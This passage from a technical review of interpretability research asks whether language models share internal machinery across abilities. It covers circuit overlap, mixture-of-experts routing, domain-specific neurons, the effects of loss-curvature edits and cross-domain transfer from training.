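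The other three shared components are attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that has little to do with the question, so this head seems to do routine processing. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, mainly to whatever the task requires: the digits in a sum, the words "true" and "false" in a logical expression, or the names in a sentence. The third splits its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels. The second head could be part of a shared algorithm for finding relevant information, though an attention pattern does not show what a head does with the information it collects.

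Li and Subramani offer three interpretations of the overlap. MLP blocks may be shared infrastructure that stores knowledge and converts words into a form that later layers can use. Models may also represent more features than they have dimensions, so tasks that use different features inevitably share a component. Finally, training may favor reusable operations, which would help a model handle new tasks. In that case, the overlap would be a useful property of the model rather than a failure of the method.

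In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Researchers had often taken such overlap as evidence of a common algorithm, but Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two circuits simply because every task needs it. The component circuits they found overlap even for addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common.

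It is also unclear which components belong in a circuit. The scores from EAP-IG and RelP correlate at only 0.36. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, and a search with RelP might not find the same 17 components.

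### Experts that serve every subject

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has dozens of smaller MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small network called a router gives every expert a weight. Only the few experts with the highest weights process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those weights. This design might lead some experts to specialize in mathematics and others in law.

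In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found little sign that experts specialize by domain in three mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six of 64 plus two that are always on. The researchers sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, including mathematics, chemistry, the humanities, and business and law. They averaged the routing weights over each domain's questions and listed the experts with the highest averages.

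The lists for different domains overlapped at about 0.87 in all three models, measured the same way as for circuits. Two lists of eight experts that share seven overlap at 7/9, or 0.78, so two domains' lists usually differ by one expert or none. Random lists of eight from 64 would overlap at about 0.07. Wang and colleagues then identified a "standing committee" in each layer, made up of the experts that ranked high in nearly every domain and whose rank varied little. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

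By default, the researchers recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so the router could send this last token to the same experts even if it sent the words of a physics question and a law question to different ones. This could explain much of the overlap.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups, to check whether committees depended on the exam format. Small committees appeared again, but with mostly different members. The committees for exam questions and web text shared one expert in eight of the 14 reported layers and none in the other six. The model seems to have a different committee for each kind of text rather than one for all text. Membership also depends on how many experts the router may use. When they reduced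 this number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

Wang and colleagues suppressed the committee only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. The committee's experts clearly matter, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing random experts or equally busy ones. They also report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the damage was equal across the nine domains.

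They interpret the committee as organizing reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply specialist knowledge. As evidence, they report that the router sends words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to the same committee members in several domains, but spreads technical terms across many experts. Routine text processing could produce the same pattern, because an expert can process "suppose" in every subject without doing any of the reasoning that follows it.

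### Neurons shared across languages and tasks

A common algorithm is more plausible when the tasks differ only in language. A sum has the same solution in Thai and in German, and a model with a separate method for each language would have to learn the same procedure repeatedly.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, searched 20 models for neurons that matter in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They use "neuron" in the same broad sense as Ji and colleagues. They assigned a neuron to a language if removing it would noticeably change the model's output on a set of 1,000 sentences in that language. They called a neuron shared if it was assigned to all six languages and exclusive otherwise, so even a neuron common to five languages counted as exclusive. Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3% of a model,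 as did each language's exclusive neurons.

Models with a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons scored higher on translated versions of MMLU and of grade-school mathematics problems. Within groups of related models of similar size, the correlation between this ratio and the scores averaged 0.92. An internal general factor requires this kind of link between a model's internals and its scores.

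However, the groups are very small. One has only three models: Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. With three models, two unrelated quantities would correlate at 0.92 or more about one time in eight. Several groups are less likely to show the same pattern by chance, but each group follows successive generations of one product, so the correlation may only reflect general progress over time.

Chen and colleagues also found that removing shared or exclusive neurons damaged the model badly, while removing an equal number of random neurons hardly affected perplexity. In older models, such as the Qwen1.5 series, removing either kind did about the same damage. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones.

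They conclude that shared neurons in newer models have become "language-agnostic" and may support abstract thought. The ablations do not establish this, because a rise in perplexity does not show damage to reasoning in particular. Losing the few critical neurons that every task needs would also raise perplexity. To support the stronger claim, an ablation would have to harm reasoning in all six languages while leaving the model able to write fluently in each.

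Some neurons are also common to different tasks in one language. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, studied four tasks: recognizing names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. For each task, they found 100 neurons that helped the model and 100 that hindered it. Some neurons appeared in the sets for all four tasks, and changing their activity affected each task similarly. When the researchers excluded these shared neurons and silenced the others chosen for a task, they mainly harmed performance on that task.

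All four tasks used the same multiple-choice format, with four options and a worked example, so the common neurons may help a model choose an answer letter rather than understand language. Li and colleagues also found neurons that helped with one task and hindered another. These neurons are shared, but strengthening them would not make the model better at both tasks.

### One attention head in different tasks

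An ablation shows whether two tasks need a component, but not whether the component does the same thing in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) examined this by changing the question while keeping the facts fixed. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One question asked whether the first two links were both present, forming a path, and the other asked whether the direct link from A to C was present.

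The researchers slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the effect on later parts of the model. In all five models they tested, the pattern of effects depended on the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled one head's effect on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their units. The switch also reduced the first head's effect on another part of the model, from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

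In a second experiment, the researchers changed the task without changing the prompt. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's and Qwen3-14B's average activity when the prompt asked for fact 1 and when it asked for fact 2, then subtracted the first average from the second. Adding this difference at an early layer made each model read fact 2 when the prompt asked for fact 1, and subtracting it made each model read fact 1 when the prompt asked for fact 2. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random changes to the same layer never altered an answer.

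The same heads then responded to different information. The share of one later head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. But restoring that head's original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the model's preference between the answers, so the switch must involve many other parts.

Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the state of the network around it. They tested this by using measurements from the model's current state to predict how a change in one head would affect another. Compared with averaging the measurements from both states, this reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. A head's role therefore depends on the task in both models, but accounting for this helps predict its effects much more in Gemma.

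A model could also use the same algorithm to read fact 1 and fact 2. For example, one head could fetch whichever fact the instruction specifies, much as the shared head in Llama-3.2-3B attends to digits in one task and names in another. Such heads could be one of the bottlenecks described in process overlap theory if they work more reliably in stronger models than in weaker ones.

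## Evidence that different kinds of task use different parts

Li and Subramani found that neurons were far more specific to a task than whole components, but they studied only six tasks, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the brain network that supports them in people. Largely separate networks support language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's thoughts and feelings. They tested whether tasks that use the same network in people also use the same neurons in a language model.

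### Finding the neurons behind a sum

Each task is a set of minimal pairs, each made up of two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. In a grammar task, the correct verb is "are" after "the keys" and "is" after "the key". In a social task, Ali has just won a competition in one prompt and lost it in the other, and the model must complete a sentence about how Ali feels.

One pair of addition prompts is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", whose answers are 101 and 102. Han and colleagues scored each neuron with attribution patching, a simpler form of the estimate that Li and Subramani used. They subtracted the neuron's activity on the second prompt from its activity on the first, then multiplied the difference by how sensitive the model's preference for 101 over 102 is to that neuron.

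| Neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the last digit, and later layers use the result | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Detects the last digit, but later layers ignore it | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognizes that the prompt is a sum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The calculation is quick because one backward pass through the model gives the sensitivity of every neuron at once. Han and colleagues measured each MLP neuron's activity at the last token before the answer and added up its scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about 1,000 pairs. They then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for that task, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

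### Overlap and damage

The overlap between two tasks' lists, measured as it was for Li and Subramani's circuits, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6% if they are not. When the researchers sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains.

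However, even tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times more than chance would predict. If each task's list were a random 0.1% of a model's neurons, the overlap would be about 0.05%. Part of the excess arises because the important reasoning neurons are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by disrupting the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Suppose the first task is addition and the second is predicting the output of a short Python program. They would give the model the Python question but set the addition neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative version of that question. If those neurons carry information that the answer depends on, the model should tend to answer wrongly. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and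 by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
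| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation results were not statistically significant.

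In all six models, damage to the same domain was about 6 to 12 times as large as damage to other domains. The ratio did not rise steadily with model size. It was 6.1 in the smallest model, 12.3 in a 32-billion-parameter model and 8.5 in the largest.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary and prompt formats, so the neurons might respond to wording rather than to a kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3 to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. Random guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, so the prompts alone do not produce the four groups.

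But GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, age and training, not only in whether it can do the tasks, and it may also represent wording in less detail. A more direct check compared neuron overlap with the similarity of the prompts. Tasks in the same domain overlapped more than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three simple measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with one that compares the meaning of whole sentences. Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part of the overlap, though not all of it.

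### Formal reasoning as a specialty

The formal tasks matter most for the question of a general factor because, in people, they use the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to this network reduces fluid intelligence. If language models had an equivalent network, its neurons should also be important for difficult physical and social problems.

Disrupting the formal-reasoning neurons, by contrast, lowered scores by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points elsewhere, so these neurons look like a specialized system for mathematics, logic and code. Disrupting them even affected other domains slightly less than disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons did.

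This is evidence against one natural candidate for an internal general factor, but the choice of tasks limits its strength. Nearly all are short questions that the models usually answer correctly. The multiple-demand network responds more strongly as tasks get harder, and a system for managing long or unfamiliar problems might contribute little to a sum like "86 + 15". Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the match between tasks and networks is partly an assumption.

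### What minimal pairs leave out

The third imaginary neuron above recognizes that the prompt is a sum. The model may need it for every sum, but it scores zero because it is equally active on both prompts. The analysis can't detect any component that works the same way on both halves of a pair, which could include neurons that keep track of the instruction or maintain the format of the answer. The main ablation can't detect them either, because replacing an activation of 3.0 with 3.0 changes nothing. Minimal pairs are good for finding components that decide between two answers, but a general ability might lie in components the model needs to produce any answer at all.

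Han and colleagues' analysis also scores only MLP neurons, though attention heads are an obvious place to look for a process that every task uses. It would miss a head like the one in Li and Subramani's circuits that attended to digits, names or logical values as the task required. It also covers only the last token, so it misses work that the model finishes earlier in the prompt.

The results also depend on the 0.1% cutoff, and the table shows how they change with longer lists. The overlaps are averages over all six models. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone and weight the four domains equally.

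| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

With the top 5% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, and disrupting one domain's neurons substantially harms performance in the others. Longer lists overlap more by chance, and changing so many neurons may do some general damage. But the trend also fits a model in which a few highly specialized neurons work alongside many that contribute less and are used in several domains.

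Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with two other methods, setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity. Same-domain damage was still larger than cross-domain damage in every domain, so the separation does not depend on giving the model misleading values. But the damage was much smaller than with the original method. Disrupting formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with the original method, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. When these neurons are only silenced, the model can usually still find the answer by other means.

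These checks do not solve the problem of shared machinery. Setting the sum-recognizing neuron to zero would be disruptive, but the researchers did this only to neurons that had scored well on minimal pairs, which that neuron had not. Finding machinery common to all domains would require choosing neurons in another way, for example by comparing ordinary questions with text that poses no problem.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found difficulties with that kind of comparison in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*. They borrowed two procedures from brain imaging. One picks out units that are more active during hard arithmetic than easy arithmetic, and the other picks out units that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. The units were the outputs of whole transformer layers rather than MLP neurons. Silencing the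 arithmetic units often harmed performance on false-belief questions more than silencing the false-belief units did.

This could mean that hard arithmetic activates a general system, but the procedure probably failed to find the parts that matter. Across 16 models, silencing the most active 1% of units did no more harm than silencing random ones. Han and colleagues' method is stronger here because activity is a poor guide to importance, and their method also uses each neuron's effect on the answer.

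*On Emergent Social World Models*, by Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), used similar procedures with far more example stories. It found suggestive evidence that models use some of the same units for two kinds of social task, inferring what people believe and working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. That correlation alone does not show a special connection between them, since Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks as different as mathematics and reading.

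### Knowledge, arithmetic and logic

Another way to divide up a model is to separate the weights that many texts depend on from those that matter for only a few. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) did this by measuring curvature. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A direction is a particular combination of small changes to many weights, and it has high curvature if nudging the weights that way makes the loss rise steeply.

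Suppose a model learns from 1,000 texts. Nudging its weights in direction A raises the loss by 0.01 on every text, perhaps because A supports basic grammar. Nudging them in direction B raises the loss by 1 on a single memorized poem and doesn't affect the other texts. B is 100 times as important as A for the poem, but its average effect is only 0.001, a tenth of A's. When curvature is measured over a large body of text, the high-curvature directions are therefore the ones that many texts share, and the low-curvature directions include the ones that store individual passages.

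Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature in OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They edited three of its 32 MLP blocks, keeping the directions that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleting the others. The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose moderately, from 19.0 to 22.8, while other abilities declined to very different degrees.

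| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one grade-school problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original model's word for word until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, when it gave 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

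Psychologists make a similar distinction between fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability, which consists of knowledge and practiced skills. The comparison works well for factual questions, where the edited model could still find an answer in a passage but could no longer recall some facts. It works less well for arithmetic, because a sum with new numbers is an unfamiliar problem, yet the damage to arithmetic resembled the damage to stored knowledge. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

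In people, fluid and crystallized ability correlate strongly even though they are different abilities. Factual memory and logic could also correlate strongly in language models, even if the two depend on different weights.

Merullo and colleagues found that deleting low-curvature directions harmed memory and spared logic, but they did not find weights whose removal had the opposite effect. Logic may simply be harder to disrupt because there are more ways to reach the right answer. The researchers also chose which layers to edit by searching for the best suppression of recitation, so editing other layers might give a different pattern.

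These results seem to conflict with Han and colleagues' study, in which arithmetic and logic belonged to the same group. Both findings can be true, because tasks that share 20% of their most important neurons still differ in the other 80%. Arithmetic could use the same neurons as logic to represent the structure of a problem, plus weights that are useful for little else to get the digits right.

A smaller study, *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025), did look for damage in both directions. It compared factual questions with reasoning problems, including puzzles in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language. Disabling the parts associated with recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random sets of parts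 of the same size lowered both recall and reasoning by 2%.

Separate systems would produce this pattern, but the evidence is limited. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% loss is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, although the methods describe only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning, but two of the three layers they list as consistently specialized for reasoning are early ones (layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28).

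### Neurons with one main job

For years, many researchers believed that a model's layers represented more concepts than they had neurons, so that each neuron took part in representing many unrelated concepts. If most neurons did work this way, low overlap between tasks would be hard to interpret, and separating abilities neuron by neuron would be nearly impossible.

Several studies from late 2026 challenge that view. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activity is included.

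The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested how much weak neuron activity matters in a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, though some mixed unrelated functions.

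In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

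A neuron with one narrow function can contribute to very different tasks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John". It helps the model name both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel, so a test of computer security and a test of religious knowledge could both depend on it. These studies therefore make separate abilities easier to study but do not show that the abilities are separate. Han and colleagues' ablations are more direct evidence that they are.

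The low number of neurons needed at each step may also be less striking than it looks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed if each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models have more specialized neurons available and use more of them for each word.

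### Shared blocks, separate neurons

Evidence that tasks share components is compatible with evidence that they use separate neurons, because a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 MLP blocks with 27,648 neurons each. The top 0.1% of neurons for each task would be 1,769, or about 28 per block if they were spread evenly. Addition and a question about someone's feelings could each rely on a different set of 28 neurons in every block, and both would still depend on all 64 blocks.

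Han and colleagues found that the three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers but used mostly different neurons there. Language also used many neurons in the early layers, perhaps because a model has to parse a sentence before reasoning about it.

Different kinds of task probably share some parts at every level. Attention heads, neurons that are equally active on both halves of a minimal pair, and the handful of critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found could all serve every domain. Specialized neurons may also exchange information through shared patterns of activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models keep a privileged set of internal representations available for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Separate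 neurons for physics and social reasoning could then put their results in the same workspace. Differences in how well that workspace functions might affect many abilities, although nobody has shown that they explain why some models outscore others.

### Which explanations of the correlations survive

The evidence is strongest against the idea that a single group of neurons does the reasoning for every domain. A common cause could still lie in the parts of the model that minimal pairs cancel out, or be spread throughout the model.

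Thomson's sampling theory needs revision. If tasks drew on neurons at random, a language task would overlap with mathematics as much as two mathematics tasks overlap with each other. But language tasks overlap only 1.0% with other domains, while formal tasks overlap 14.2% with one another. A version in which related tasks draw on the same group of neurons fits better, especially since the domains overlap more when the count includes weaker neurons. However, the theory concerns elements that differ between models, and researchers have measured overlap only within each model.

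Process overlap theory predicts that each domain has its own specialized processes and that a few shared processes limit performance in every domain. Han and colleagues' results fit the prediction about specialized processes. They leave the one about shared processes largely untested because they don't cover attention heads or constantly active neurons, which are the most likely places for a bottleneck.

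The ablation results are easiest to explain by mutualism or by developers' separate work on each skill, since under either explanation abilities can fail separately in a finished model. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to train a model on one skill and measure its other skills.

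## Whether one change can improve many abilities at once

If many abilities depend on a common factor, changing that factor should be able to improve them as well as damage them. Developers already know that training a model on more text makes it better at almost everything.

### Prediction loss

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model reads text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit and 1/8 means 3 bits. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss.

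Loss also measures compression, because arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store text in about as many bits as the model's total loss. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured bits per character for 31 models on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics fell almost linearly as loss rose. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so loss accounted for roughly 90% of the variance in average scores.

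Those figures apply only to well-trained base models, which have not yet been instruction-tuned. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also objects that code follows strict formal rules, so a result for natural language may not apply to it.

Newer work shows that loss can fall without every ability improving equally. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) studies looped models, which run some of their layers several times for each token. It estimates that r passes through a layer are worth r^φ separate layers. Measured from loss on ordinary text, φ was 0.46, so four passes were worth about 1.9 layers. Measured from answers to reading comprehension questions, φ was 0.71, so four passes were worth about 2.7 layers. A looped model and an ordinary one with the same loss could therefore differ in reading comprehension.

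Researchers calculate loss from a model's predictions, and the model doesn't use it to answer questions. Two of the experiments on damaged models also count against the idea that loss reflects a single property that causes both good predictions and good answers. When Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature directions from OLMo-2 7B, its loss rose by 0.26 bits per token and its logical reasoning barely changed. When Ji and colleagues silenced the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B, its loss rose by 0.31 bits per token and all four of its benchmark scores dropped to zero. The models and texts were different, but if loss tracked one underlying ability, such similar increases in loss should not have come with such different changes in performance.

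Loss is better seen as another summary of many abilities. Knowing chemistry makes some sentences in ordinary text easier to predict, and others require arithmetic, so a model with entirely separate skills would lower its average loss by improving each of them. More pretraining is one change that improves many abilities, but only in a weak sense, because the extra text covers every subject. To find out whether progress in one subject spreads to others, researchers have to train a model on that subject alone.

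### Training on one kind of problem

Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

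| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All 16 scores rose, and training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. However, much of the gain may come from learning how to give an answer, rather than from a shared improvement in reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The base model scored 8 to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. After training on mathematics, it scored 20%, which is still worse than guessing.

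Other studies also suggest that this kind of training brings out skills the model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science gained most from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. It cites earlier work in which even spurious rewards improved mathematics scores. Such rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the skill must come from pretraining. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, though it did poorly on the games.

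Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in succession and compared each with a model trained only on the domain being tested. This is a fairer test of transfer, because all the models had learned to answer the kind of question they were tested on. Adding another domain lowered the score in 16 of 24 cases and raised it in seven. Most changes were small, but training on mathematics after science cut the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. The model trained on mathematics first scored 40.8% in science.

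How developers train a model can matter as much as what they train it on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning and the other two to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, which included long reasoning for only one of the two.

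| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
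| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study, including five not shown here. Imitating long reasoning improved the two mathematics scores almost as much but made the model worse at programming and following instructions. Better mathematics therefore doesn't by itself improve the other abilities. The broad gains must depend on something else about reinforcement learning, perhaps that it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that it shifted the model's internal activity and word choice less than imitation did.

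Planning scores rose by more than 50 points in all three versions. The version that imitated short solutions gained 59 points on planning but only 3 on AIME, so the improvement in planning probably had little to do with mathematical skill. As with GPQA, the base model may have scored poorly because it could not answer in the required form.

### Knowledge and agents

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step and trained separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code, or subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered scores in the other two domains by an average of 1.8, because performance on legal, financial and medical questions fell by more than programming improved. Training on code also made the model worse at the legal, financial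 and medical questions.

The losses are not inevitable. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. They also compared 18 public models with the versions they were trained from. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 elsewhere, but the change elsewhere ranged from −28 to +24. A finance model's score on medical questions fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Those questions have only three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%, and scores this low must mostly reflect failures to answer properly. Similar failures could exaggerate other gains and losses.

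Transfer between agent tasks is weaker still. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a household (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). The success rate in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. The success rate in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons.

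Performance did not always improve, even on closely related tasks. The household and laboratory environments both require an agent to find and handle objects. But when one version of the model improved by 61 points in the household, its success rate in the laboratory fell from 18% to 10%.

Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the color of a wall, usually reduced the losses. One model's success rate in the household fell from 22% to 17% after ordinary training in WebShop, but rose to 26% after training with the extra details. The agent may have learned to pick out what mattered, a skill that many tasks require. However, its results in the puzzle and the laboratory were still worse than before training.

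These experiments used text alone, so they do not show whether training on mathematics would help a model interpret images or sound.

### Running the middle layers twice

Training on a domain changes a model's weights and exposes it to new problems. A more direct way to look for one change that improves many abilities is to keep the weights fixed and repeat some of the layers. David Noel Ng (2026) tried this in *LLM Neuroanatomy* with Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. The model ran layers 0 to 51, then went back to layer 45 and continued to the end, so it ran seven of its middle layers twice.

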